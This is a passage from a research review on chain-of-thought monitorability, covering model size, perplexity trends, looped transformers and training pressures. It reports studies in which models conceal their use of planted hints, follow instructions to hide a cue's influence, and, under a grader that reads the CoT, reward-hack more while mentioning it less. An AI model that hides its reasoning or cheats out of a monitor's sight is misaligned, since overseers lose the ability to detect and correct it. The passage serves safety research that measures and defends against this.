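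The equal scores are weak evidence that size doesn't matter. A G-mean of 35% is a g-mean² of about 0.12, roughly half of what a monitor could get by flagging at random. Two models can easily tie at that level if neither model's CoT contains much about the cue. After training intended to make the CoT more faithful, the largest model reached 70% and the smallest 61%, so the larger model gained more. This fits OpenAI's earlier suggestion that small models may be worse at using a CoT effectively.

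Parameter counts are also hard to compare in this family, because the two larger models are mixtures of experts. The one with 30 billion parameters uses only 3 billion for each token, and the one with 235 billion uses only 22 billion. The larger of these did not clearly outperform the smaller, which mentioned the cue's influence more often both when that influence was real and when it wasn't.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. According to Xin's summary, training method and model family were better predictors than parameter count of whether a model acknowledged a hint. This comparison is across families, so it can't show how size matters within one. It does suggest that differences in training can outweigh the effect of size.

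Neither Xin nor Hase and Potts varied reasoning effort to match their models' scores, so their results don't contradict the trade-off OpenAI reported between size and effort, or confirm it for other companies' models.

### Control over the CoT

Size could also affect monitoring by making models better at controlling what they write in their CoTs. OpenAI tested this in March 2026 with CoT-Control, which takes problems from five existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to software repair, and adds instructions about the wording or style of the CoT. Of the 13 reasoning models tested, the least controllable followed these instructions in 0.1% of its CoTs.

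In two families of open-weight models, larger models complied somewhat more often, but the effect tapered off at larger sizes. Models complied less often when they thought for longer, so a small model at high effort has an advantage on this measure as well as on monitorability. RL also reduced control in one open model, although OpenAI's November 2026 study found that RL can increase control.

Longer thinking may have part of its effect simply because it gives the model more sentences in which to slip. Suppose a model follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences and a single slip counts as failure. It would comply throughout a 10-sentence CoT about 90% of the time, but throughout a 200-sentence one only about 13% of the time, with no change in its underlying ability. A model trying to hide something would still be at a real disadvantage when it thinks for longer, since it would have to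 avoid giving itself away in every sentence.

Larger models tend to follow all kinds of instructions better, so the size effect may not reflect any special ability to manage their reasoning. OpenAI also did not test models that had their own reason to evade a monitor, although it did tell some models that their CoT was being observed, which raised compliance slightly. It also ran an automated search for prompts that would increase models' control over their CoT, but the gains transferred poorly to new types of instruction.

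If the effect of size levels off at the frontier as it did in the two open-weight families, increasing model size further will add little control over the CoT. A large jump in controllability from one generation to the next would then have to come from something other than size.

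## Statistical studies of pretraining quality and unwritten reasoning

Comparing models within one developer's family gives only a few data points, and the larger models usually have better pretraining as well as more parameters. Another approach is to score how well base models of many ages and sizes predict text, then check whether that score tracks how well the finished models reason without writing. OpenAI did this with its own models in the pretraining part of its November 2026 study and found that lower base-model perplexity correlates with better no-CoT reasoning. In the December analysis, draganover calls the correlation strong and extends it to models from other developers.

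### What perplexity measures

Researchers can test a base model on any text by checking the probability it gave to each actual next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives a probability of 1/2 to "really", 1/4 to "like" and 1/8 to "chocolate" (the numbers are invented). The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4.

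This number should track unwritten reasoning because, in pretraining, a model has to predict each token in a single pass through the network. If a web page contains "17 × 24 = 408", no written steps come between the equals sign and the answer, so the model can predict 408 only by remembering it or by calculating it internally. A model that improves at predicting such passages is improving at reasoning without a CoT.

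But two base models with equal perplexity may differ in how well they reason silently, because log-perplexity is an average over all tokens and most tokens need no calculation. A model could lower its log-perplexity by learning more names and stock phrases without getting better at arithmetic. The mixture-of-experts experiments by Jelassi and colleagues suggest that this can happen, since extra experts helped memory much more than reasoning.

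Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, but the first model's tokenizer cuts it into ten tokens and the second's cuts it into eight. The second model has the higher log-perplexity per token, although it predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the company's published figures may not correct for the change.

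### How to calculate a no-CoT time horizon

To calculate a time horizon, researchers collect tasks and estimate how long a skilled person needs for each. They then have the model answer without reasoning first, and fit a curve to its success rate:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model solves a task that takes a person t minutes, k is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

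Suppose a model solves 80% of two-minute tasks and 20% of eight-minute tasks. The fitted curve has h = 4 and k = 2, so the model's no-CoT time horizon is four minutes. The curve also predicts that the model will solve about 94% of one-minute tasks and 6% of sixteen-minute tasks. The horizon is four minutes rather than the midpoint of five because the curve depends on ratios of task lengths, and four is twice two and half of eight.

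It can be hard to stop a model from reasoning, since companies don't always let outside users switch the CoT off. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post, the post excluded any of Anthropic's Claude models that reasoned on more than 10% of samples. For the remaining Claude models, it counted a sample as wrong if the model had reasoned.

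The second rule makes horizons look shorter, but probably not by much. If the model in the example reasoned on 8% of its samples, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks, its measured horizon would drop from 4 minutes to about 3.7. The drop would be larger if the model broke the rule mainly on hard tasks.

Excluding models is a bigger problem for studying monitorability. The first rule removes any model that keeps explaining itself when told to answer immediately, and such a model has an unusually strong habit of writing down its reasoning.

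### Why a straight line can mean fast growth

The relation between perplexity and no-CoT capability is linear according to Barlark, and implies exponential growth in that capability. Both can be true if the line relates log-perplexity to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ h = a − b × L

L is the base model's log-perplexity, and a and b are fitted constants. Equal falls in L multiply the horizon by the same factor. As an invented example, if b were 20, each fall of 0.05 would double the horizon, so three would raise it from 4 minutes to 32.

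How quickly that happens depends on how quickly perplexity falls. OpenAI recently published perplexity figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. On the fitted lines, it fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the three years before February.

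With the invented slope above, the no-CoT time horizon would double every 27 months at the earlier rate and in under four months at the later one. The horizon can grow this much faster even if the relation between perplexity and reasoning stays the same.

The forecast in draganover's post reflects this faster pace. According to Barlark, draganover estimates that an unreleased OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) with no visible reasoning, and that models will manage hour-long tasks by 2027 if the trend holds. The range alone makes the date uncertain, because reaching an hour takes about 1.3 doublings from 25 minutes, two from 15 minutes and a quarter of one from 50.

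The fitted line also depends on which models are included. OpenAI's fit includes GPT-6 Astra, but draganover refitted the line without it because Astra does much better without a chain of thought than expected from the earlier models.

### How much the data can support

OpenAI's models give weaker evidence of a trend than one would expect from so many. Mowshowitz reads the figures as showing that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and began its large fall only with GPT-5.3. Any trend line through these models therefore depends heavily on the few from 2026, which also had newer post-training and, in Astra's case, possibly a new architecture. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve results from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small.

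Another difficulty is that perplexity has fallen and no-CoT capability has risen over the same years. Any other steady trend in that period, such as more RL, cleaner data or larger networks, would correlate with both.

Models from other developers help with both problems, because companies reach a given perplexity at different dates and by different methods. According to Barlark, draganover's check estimates the perplexity of 25 open-weight models on internal code, Google Docs and Slack messages from a single alignment team. Because this text is private, a model is unlikely to score well by having memorised it in training. But one team's documents are a narrow sample of language, and a model trained on more technical discussion might predict them well for reasons unrelated to its reasoning.

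Some evidence suggests that the choice of text matters less than one might fear. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured open-weight base models on three separate mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all of it newer than the models' training data. The mixtures gave strongly correlated scores and nearly the same main result. This also weakens the objection to OpenAI's figures that newer models predict code better only because their developers train them on more of it. However, scores agreed less closely between individual datasets than between mixtures of three, which is a reason for some caution about a test set from one team.

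### Pretraining quality or benchmark score

Perplexity is a measure of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Pachocki also proposes perplexity as a common yardstick that companies could use to pace AI development. If perplexity does measure capability, a correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning is what we would expect if general capability explains unwritten reasoning.

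Testing whether unwritten reasoning depends on pretraining quality or on general capability requires models whose perplexity and benchmark scores have moved separately, and there are many of these. Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 as coming almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-5.2 scores far higher than GPT-4 on benchmarks, but its base model predicts code about equally well. The two should have similar no-CoT time horizons if unwritten reasoning depends on pretraining quality, while GPT-5.2's should be much longer if unwritten reasoning rises with general capability. The comparison is imperfect because a change of tokenizer could have hidden some real improvement in pretraining.

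Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and one trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Each model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity, corrected for differences between tokenizers, accurately predicted its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (R² = 0.90). At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved.

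So if two models have equally good base models and come out 18 months apart, the later one will typically score about 10 points higher. If two models have the same score, the later one will usually have the worse base model, because improved post-training made up the difference. Given the relation that OpenAI and draganover report, that later model should be able to do less reasoning without writing it out.

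This is the best statistical support for the view that pretraining quality matters separately from benchmark scores, but it is indirect because it combines two results from different sets of models. Ivanov did not measure no-CoT capability, which post-training may also have been improving. If developers had learned to train models to answer more questions immediately, the later model could match the earlier one in no-CoT capability despite its weaker pretraining. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result transfers to closed frontier models.

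The policy that draganover draws from the data allows for other influences on no-CoT capability. Barlark writes that stopping the growth of this capability would probably require halting perplexity improvements, but that this would not be enough, since changes in architecture could still increase the capability. A cap on perplexity might also be easy to evade. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, but it could be as capable as any other model.

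### Parameters, data or depth

A developer can lower perplexity with a larger network, more text, better text or a better design. For a given design and type of data, researchers often approximate the result with a formula of this kind:

L ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows.

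Two models with an E of 0.50 could both have a log-perplexity of 0.70 for different reasons. In the larger one, limited size might add 0.05 and limited data 0.15. In the smaller one, trained on much more text, limited size might add 0.15 and limited data 0.05. If only pretraining quality matters, the two should reason about equally well without a CoT. If size also has its own effect, the larger one should do better, perhaps because it has more layers.

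No published analysis appears to have made this comparison for no-CoT capability. OpenAI's figures can't be used for it because the company has not disclosed most of these models' parameter counts. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help show how much of the improvement came from greater efficiency, but it would not separate the effects of model size and data, because training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens.

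The recent fall in perplexity probably has several causes. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) links its start to Spud, an OpenAI model from about March 2026 that the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed earlier problems with pretraining, applied its accumulated research, and then scaled up in quick steps with unused computing power. This is a plausible guess by an outsider. If it is right, better methods and larger training runs arrived within months of each other, and their effects would be hard to separate even with a list of parameter counts.

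Greater depth from ordinary scaling is a less likely explanation for rapid growth in the horizon. Redwood Research estimated that depth would double only every three to four years on past trends. A horizon that doubles within months would therefore have to come mainly from something else, such as better use of the same layers or an architecture that repeats them.

Open-weight models offer the best chance of an answer, since their parameter counts and layers are public. Ivanov's fit predicts benchmark scores well without using size, even though the models differ in size by more than 100 times, which suggests that size may add little. However, a trillion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one differ greatly in perplexity, so the fit may already capture most of the effect of size through perplexity. The fit also concerns scores that models reached with their reasoning switched on, which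 may depend less on network size than silent reasoning does.

### The distance between the proxy and monitorability

Even if perplexity perfectly predicted a model's no-CoT capability, that would not establish how much reasoning the model writes out, since it may write out steps for tasks it could do without them.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a CoT is monitorable only if it shares some mutual information with the model's output, meaning that reading the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model cheats in half of its runs and its CoT reads the same whether or not it cheats, the mutual information is zero, and a monitor that reads only the CoT can do no better than guess. If another model cheats just as often but its CoT mentions the cheating in exactly those runs, the CoT removes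 all the uncertainty. Both models could have the same base model and the same no-CoT time horizon.

Anwar and colleagues add that this condition is not sufficient, because a monitor may still misjudge an informative CoT, and researchers can't predict that failure from perplexity or a time horizon.

In a later project, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, members of the same team rewarded models for writing CoTs that were informative about the models' outputs. They started with three models whose CoTs had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. All three became more monitorable with no change in the quality of their pretraining, since a base model's perplexity is fixed before any such training begins.

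Pretraining quality may still determine how secure that monitorability is. As no-CoT horizons lengthen, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Monitoring those tasks then depends on the models' habit of explaining themselves, which they can lose without developers seeing any drop in performance.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK's AI Security Institute expected, in the frontier models the institute tests before release. This matches the direction of the perplexity trend, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because each new model also differs from the last in its post-training.

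OpenAI's earlier comparison of model sizes at equal pass rates comes closest to directly linking perplexity to monitorability. The larger models were less monitorable and almost certainly had lower perplexity, but they also had more parameters and layers. As in the statistical studies, the effect of perplexity can't be separated from the effects of size and depth.

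## Experiments with looped transformers

Looped transformers let researchers separate depth from size, because they can run a looped model's layers more times without adding parameters and, in some models, without any new training. Whether looping harms monitorability became a practical question in September 2026, with reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

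### How a looped transformer works

An ordinary transformer passes each token's vector through its layers once. A looped transformer feeds the vectors from the last of its repeated layers back into the first, so they go through the same layers again with the same weights. After a set number of loops, the model picks its next token in the usual way.

Some developers repeat the whole stack of layers. Others repeat only the middle layers and run the rest once. Wang and colleagues define a model's effective depth as the number of layers that a token passes through, counting repeats:

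effective depth = fixed layers + loops × repeated layers

ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has 48 layers and normally runs all of them four times, for an effective depth of 192. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats only some of its middle layers.

Designers also have to choose what passes from one loop to the next. The simplest choice is to pass on the full vector at every position, so that each loop continues from where the last one stopped. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) compares this with a design in which each loop starts again from the original token vectors but can look up what the previous loop stored about earlier positions. Starting again makes the model faster to run, but it can compute less than when the full vectors are passed on.

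Developers normally choose the number of loops before training. They can keep it fixed, or vary it at random during training so that the network learns to give usable results with different numbers of loops. In some models, including Ouro, users can also change the number after training. Ouro has a gate that can vary the number of loops for each token.

*Primers • Looped Transformers*, an introduction to the field, describes computation in a looped model as "a runtime resource rather than a static architectural choice". Each extra loop runs the same layers again, so it adds computation but needs no extra memory for weights.

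### Loops within a token and states that carry across tokens

A standard looped model has to write a token before it can build on the result from its last layer, no matter how many loops it runs, so longer reasoning has to go through the text.

Another kind of design removes that limit by feeding the model's internal state forward from one token to the next. Yifan Zhang, Jichen Feng and Shihan Qin proposed one in September 2026. According to *RLT(Recurrent Looped Transformer)* (2026), a Korean-language summary of their report, each new token lengthens the recurrent path by the depth of the decoder, the part of the network that generates text. With a hypothetical 20-layer decoder, the path would be 20,000 layers long after 1,000 tokens. The model would still write tokens, but it would no longer need them to store its intermediate steps, so it could reason at length while writing something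 unrelated.

In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it*, Hashim (2026) explains that researchers use "neuralese" to mean a model's internal reasoning in a form people can't reliably understand. Hashim describes looping as a very small but potentially significant step towards it. The two kinds of design may also become harder to distinguish. The variant of Bai's that uses less compute can generate text with one pass per token, reading what earlier passes stored, and can run more loops than it was trained with.

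### What extra loops add

Extra loops help most on tasks that repeat the same kind of step. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* shows that a model looped T times can simulate T steps of CoT reasoning. In its experiments, single-layer networks, looped as many times as the task needed, added 32 numbers with 99.6% accuracy and followed a chain of 32 references through a text with 99.5% accuracy. In language models, accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so going from two loops to four helped about as much as going from four to eight. Tasks that needed more reasoning gained more.

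More loops don't automatically keep improving results. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later loops overwrite correct intermediate results and can undo a finished solution. Liu added a component that learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each update to accept. With it, a model with 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving past 20,000 steps. It scored only 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, with two attempts per problem.

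Ouro gains little from running more than its default four loops. Wang and colleagues tested two Ouro models with CoT on eight sets of questions. In one test condition, doubling the loops to eight raised the larger model's average pass rate from 76.1% to 77.0% and the smaller model's from 66.7% to 67.2%. The team left out the two-loop setting because the models repeated themselves too much on hard questions.

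The number of loops is also a poor guide to how well a model reasons. Researchers can turn the state after any loop into a prediction of the next token. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Zhang, 2026) strengthens the final prediction by contrasting it with an earlier one. Without further training, this raised Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's score from 61.9% to 73.3% on a mathematics competition and Huginn's from 22.6% to 31.7% on a programming test. The models could then run half as many loops and still match or beat their ordinary scores with all loops.

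### Better pretraining or a separate effect

Looping could raise no-CoT capability by lowering perplexity, which would make it one more way to pretrain a better model. It could also raise no-CoT capability beyond what perplexity predicts, and only then would architecture have a separate effect.

Suppose that each fall of 0.05 in log-perplexity doubles the no-CoT time horizon, and that an ordinary model has a horizon of four minutes. Suppose also that a looped version of it has a log-perplexity 0.05 lower, which gives a predicted horizon of eight minutes. If the measured horizon is also eight minutes, perplexity accounts for the whole gain. If it is 16 minutes, the second doubling comes from something that perplexity doesn't capture.

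There is good evidence that looping can lower perplexity. Bai pretrained looped models on 400 billion tokens and compared them with ordinary models based on OLMo3, an open-weight family. At 700 million parameters, the ordinary model needed about 1.7 times as many tokens as the looped one to predict text equally well. In a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, looping lowered perplexity by 0.75 and raised average accuracy on ten tasks by 2.1 percentage points. Because both measures improved together, we can't tell from this result whether looping helped accuracy in any way other than by improving text prediction.

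*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* can separate the effects better, because in its experiments perplexity and reasoning performance moved in opposite directions. A 12-layer model looped twice had a worse perplexity than a one-billion-parameter model with 24 separate layers (7.90 against 7.40), but it solved more math word problems (34.3% against 29.3%) and scored higher on a set of basic reasoning tasks (51.2% against 47.5%).

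Both models also had an effective depth of 24, so depth doesn't explain the difference either. A likely reason is that a layer that runs twice has to learn an operation useful at both stages, and many reasoning problems repeat an operation. The model with separate layers has more parameters to store facts in, which helps it predict text. Jelassi and colleagues similarly found that extra parameters in mixtures of experts improved memory much more than reasoning. But the looping experiment used small base models and short tasks, which is very different from measuring a frontier model's no-CoT time horizon.

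OpenAI reported in November 2026 that lower perplexity and "some architectural changes" improve no-CoT reasoning. Listing the two separately suggests that the architectural changes have an effect beyond lowering perplexity. Establishing that would require showing that models with the changes reason better without CoT than models without them at the same perplexity.

In the December 2026 post on perplexity, draganover argues that architectural improvements can separately increase no-CoT abilities further, and gives Astra's reported looping as the example. Astra is well above the trend for earlier OpenAI models, which fits this claim. But Astra also had newer post-training, so this one model can't show that looping was the cause. A firmer test would train looped and ordinary models on the same data, give them the same post-training, and compare their no-CoT capability at equal perplexity.

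### Direct tests of monitorability

Most of these studies measure reasoning or text prediction and don't use a monitor. Wang and colleagues used one in what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of monitorability in looped language models. They gave the models questions with and without a cue, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess. The monitor then judged whether the CoT showed that the model had relied on the cue.

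Their score differs from g-mean². Suppose a model solves a question in 20% of runs without the cue and 80% with it. The cue must account for at least (80 − 20)/80, or 75%, of its successes with the cue. If the monitor attributes 60% of those successes to the cue, the score is 60/75, or 80%. The team caps the score at 100% and does not penalize false alarms.

The team ran Ouro models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters at four, six and eight loops. In some runs they told the model to hide the cue's influence. Under those instructions, monitorability on three of the eight tasks fell as the number of loops increased, and it stayed roughly stable on the other five. The table shows the smaller model's results on those three tasks in one of the two concealment conditions.

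| Task | Monitorability, 4 → 8 loops | Pass rate, 4 → 8 loops | Tokens written, 4 → 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% → 41.8% | 54.0% → 49.0% | 10,276 → 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% → 23.6% | 52.4% → 59.3% | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% → 43.6% | 64.2% → 56.7% | 7,693 → 8,033 |

The model has the same weights at four loops as at eight, so neither its parameter count nor its training can explain the declines. Its CoTs became 3–5% longer, which rules out shorter writing as the cause. Capability is an unlikely explanation, since the pass rate fell on two of the tasks and rose on the third. Across all eight tasks, both models and both concealment conditions, the team found no significant correlation between the change in monitorability and the change in either pass rate or CoT length.

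The way the models wrote about the cue changed with the number of loops. At four loops, they more often named the user's guess as their target, while with more loops they tended to present it as a check on their own work or leave it out. In one logic puzzle, the CoT contained 22 marked references to the cue at four loops, six at six loops and none at eight.

This result may have little to do with the necessity argument. Copying an answer from the prompt takes almost no serial reasoning, so a model could do it silently at any of these depths. The monitor relied on the models' propensity to mention the cue, and extra loops may have made them better at following an instruction not to mention it. That would be a change in CoT controllability and wouldn't require long reasoning to move inside the network. Eight loops is also twice Ouro's default, so the model may behave differently for reasons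 that wouldn't apply to one trained with eight.

The sample is also small. The logic task had only 50 questions, with four runs each, and the team then removed any question where the cue had no positive effect at one or more of the three depths. The 36-point fall is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues tested whether looped models in general are less monitorable by comparing Nanbeige4.2-3B with six ordinary models of similar size, layer count or effective depth. Without instructions to hide the cue, Nanbeige scored 81.4% on average, while the ordinary models scored between 67.2% and 76.9%. In the concealment condition shown in the table, it scored 78.8%, near the top of the ordinary models' range of 66.2% to 79.3%. It also scored highest of the seven on logic, where Ouro had declined most.

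This comparison could have detected only a large effect. Two of the ordinary models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, are close in size but differed by almost 11 points in that condition, presumably because of their data and training. Differences like this could easily hide a loss of a few points from looping. The comparison is still evidence that a developer can build a looped model as monitorable as its ordinary competitors, at least with two loops.

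Wang and colleagues cite a less reassuring result from a September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn, evhu and Alek Westover. According to the post's title, deep recurrent models are less robustly monitorable than normal CoT models "in a setting". The two findings can both be true if the effect depends on the task, as it did in Ouro.

Small models limit all of this work. Most open looped models are base models without the later training that produces long reasoning. When Wang and colleagues tried Huginn, it rarely used the cue in a meaningful way and didn't reliably follow instructions, so they excluded it from their main tests. The largest looped model in those tests had about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and none of the tasks involved an agent taking actions over a long period.

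If looped models write down less of their reasoning, developers might try to monitor the loops instead. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima tested this on a 2.3-million-parameter model trained with RL on a task where the input leaked information about the reward. Simple classifiers given the model's activations separated the cases perfectly at every loop, but so did classifiers given its activations from before RL or only the input vectors. The classifiers had probably detected the presence of the leak, which is visible in the input, rather than what the model did with it.

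### Extra loops and extra layers

A sceptic can reasonably ask why looping deserves special concern. Running 50 layers twice gives a model the same effective depth as 100 separate layers, and developers have added layers for years without causing alarm. If only total depth matters, a model with two or three loops is no more worrying than an ordinary model two or three times as deep. Hashim reports that OpenAI's chief scientist defended Astra by pointing to its total depth.

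The main reply is that loops are easier to add than layers. Doubling a model's separate layers means training a larger network and finding the memory to run it. Doubling its loops may require only a change of setting, which is why *Primers • Looped Transformers* calls them a runtime resource. A company that has already built its training methods and software around looping could go from two loops to 20 in later models with much less effort than building a network with ten times as many layers. For this reason, some researchers want companies to avoid even a small step toward looping. According to Hashim, they think it would break a norm against giving up monitorability for performance.

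The experiments support only part of this reply. Raising the number of loops in Ouro was easy but barely improved the pass rate, and Liu found that ordinary looped models can get worse as loops increase. Each loop also takes computing time. A developer therefore can't make a modest looped model reason silently for thousands of steps just by raising the loop count. Liu's Sudoku results suggest that better designs could remove part of this obstacle, although they come from a tiny model on a narrow task.

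Ouro's monitorability scores were lower at eight loops, even though its pass rate barely changed. A developer who tested a model at four loops and released it at eight could miss a similar drop unless they repeated the monitorability tests.

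## Differences between companies' models, and training as a cause

If capability determined monitorability, ranking models by capability would also rank them by monitorability, whichever company built them. Comparisons across companies can test this prediction, but if it fails, they can't show what else is responsible, because models from different companies differ in size, architecture, pretraining and later training. Experiments that train copies of one base model in different ways are better at isolating the effect of later training, since size, architecture and pretraining stay the same.

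### Claude, GPT and Gemini models

OpenAI tested 13 models with CoT-Control, its suite of instructions about what a CoT may contain, and the more capable models did not always control their CoT better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, did better than the later, stronger Claude models. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5, although the two are close in general capability.

A general ability to follow instructions does not explain the scores either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 61.9% of the instructions when they applied to its final answer and 2.7% when they applied to its CoT. A model that can avoid a word in its answer presumably has the skill to avoid it in its reasoning too, but its training may never have taught it to apply such instructions to its CoT.

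Google's models are the clearest exception to any ranking by capability. In October, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher CoT controllability than any current model, although Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all since released more capable models. Nobody had noticed earlier because CoT-Control did not exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. According to Cheng, even Google's weaker models have more controllable CoTs than OpenAI's models.

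A gap between companies that persists among their weaker models suggests that how each company builds its models matters more than capability, but it doesn't show which part of that process is responsible. Controllability is also only a proxy for monitorability. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be able to reshape its reasoning on request and still write informative reasoning without such a request.

### Eleven models and a planted hint

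A test with planted hints measures monitorability more directly. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot extended an earlier Google DeepMind experiment on Gemini models to 11 models from six families. Each model answered 60 difficult science questions that it had usually answered correctly beforehand. Some versions of the questions included a hint that pointed to a wrong option, and an AI judge checked whether the CoT mentioned using the hint.

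A simple hint gave the wrong answer outright, for instance as an answer key, while a complex hint required a calculation. For example, with letters numbered from A = 0, a complex hint might give the answer as (H + K) mod 4, the remainder after dividing the sum by four. H is 7 and K is 10, so the sum is 17 and the remainder is 1, which corresponds to option B.

Every model silently followed simple hints more often than it chose the same wrong option without a hint. The excess was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and for Nvidia's Nemotron3-120b, but 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points, and models that used the hint wrote out the calculation.

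Dhoot then separated how often a model follows a hint from how often it conceals doing so. Suppose one model follows 80% of hints and conceals this in a quarter of those cases, while another follows 25% and conceals it in four fifths. Both follow 20% of all hints without disclosing it, but a good monitor could catch three quarters of the cases where the first model follows a hint and only a fifth of the second's.

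Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but ranked in the middle of the group for concealment. GPT-5.5 ranked highest for concealment but was only moderately likely to follow a hint. How easily a prompt can mislead a model is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor could detect that the model had been misled.

These results don't rule out a role for capability. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in the group, had the worst result on simple hints, while two weaker open-weight models had the best. Eleven models are too few to distinguish a capability trend from differences between companies.

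A further experiment has more bearing on the cause. Dhoot wrote five families of hints at three levels of difficulty, including multiplications of large numbers, repeated calculations and logic puzzles, and measured how much each model needed its CoT to decode them:

decode-necessity = accuracy with CoT − accuracy without CoT

Nearly every model decoded nearly every hint with a CoT, so an ordinary capability score on this task would hardly distinguish them. The models differed widely without one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still multiply the large numbers, most of the others could not, and gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B could decode almost nothing.

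Dhoot found little or no correlation between models' no-CoT capability and how often they concealed their use of a hint. If that capability determined what models leave out, concealment should have been highest where they didn't need to write. In every combination of model and hint, the models concealed fewer than 30% of the cases in which they followed the hint. They often wrote out calculations that they could have done silently, so the judge had reasoning to read because the models tended to explain, not because they needed to.

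Concealment was low everywhere, though, and varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. The models also had no instruction or incentive to hide the hint. Dhoot suspects that later training produced the habit of writing things out and warns that it could disappear if developers optimised models against monitors.

### When the grader can see the reasoning

Google has published evidence of this from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng quotes the results from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name. The reward in this run depended partly on the CoT. During training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking (gaining reward by cheating) became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the CoT didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

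Suppose the model committed 100 hacks at the start and, in line with the first figure, 126 in an equal sample at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks that the CoT mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the model cheated more under pressure, and all of the increase was in hacks that a monitor couldn't see in the CoT. If a monitor caught every hack the CoT mentioned and cleared 95% of honest runs, its g-mean² would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.60.

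In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the CoT, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the result much stronger than a before-and-after measurement alone, since the model could have come to mention its hacks less just because it had practised them. However, Google was analysing an existing run, and one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a flagship model.

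OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded CoTs during the RL training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.5. Its analyses found no clear reduction in monitorability. OpenAI said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and would still expect enough pressure of this kind to reduce monitorability.

The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how much the CoT influences the reward and on what the grader penalises. A grader that prefers numbered steps does little harm to monitorability, because a model can still include a plan to cheat among the steps. But if a grader penalises any CoT that contains such a plan, and the cheating itself still earns reward, the model scores highest by cheating without mentioning it in the CoT.

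Direct pressure might also explain part of the pattern among Claude models. The CoT-Control paper hypothesises that Anthropic may have optimised the CoT of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and stopped doing so for later models, which would account for the later models' lower controllability. Another possible explanation is that the later models went through more RL.

### When the grader sees only the answer

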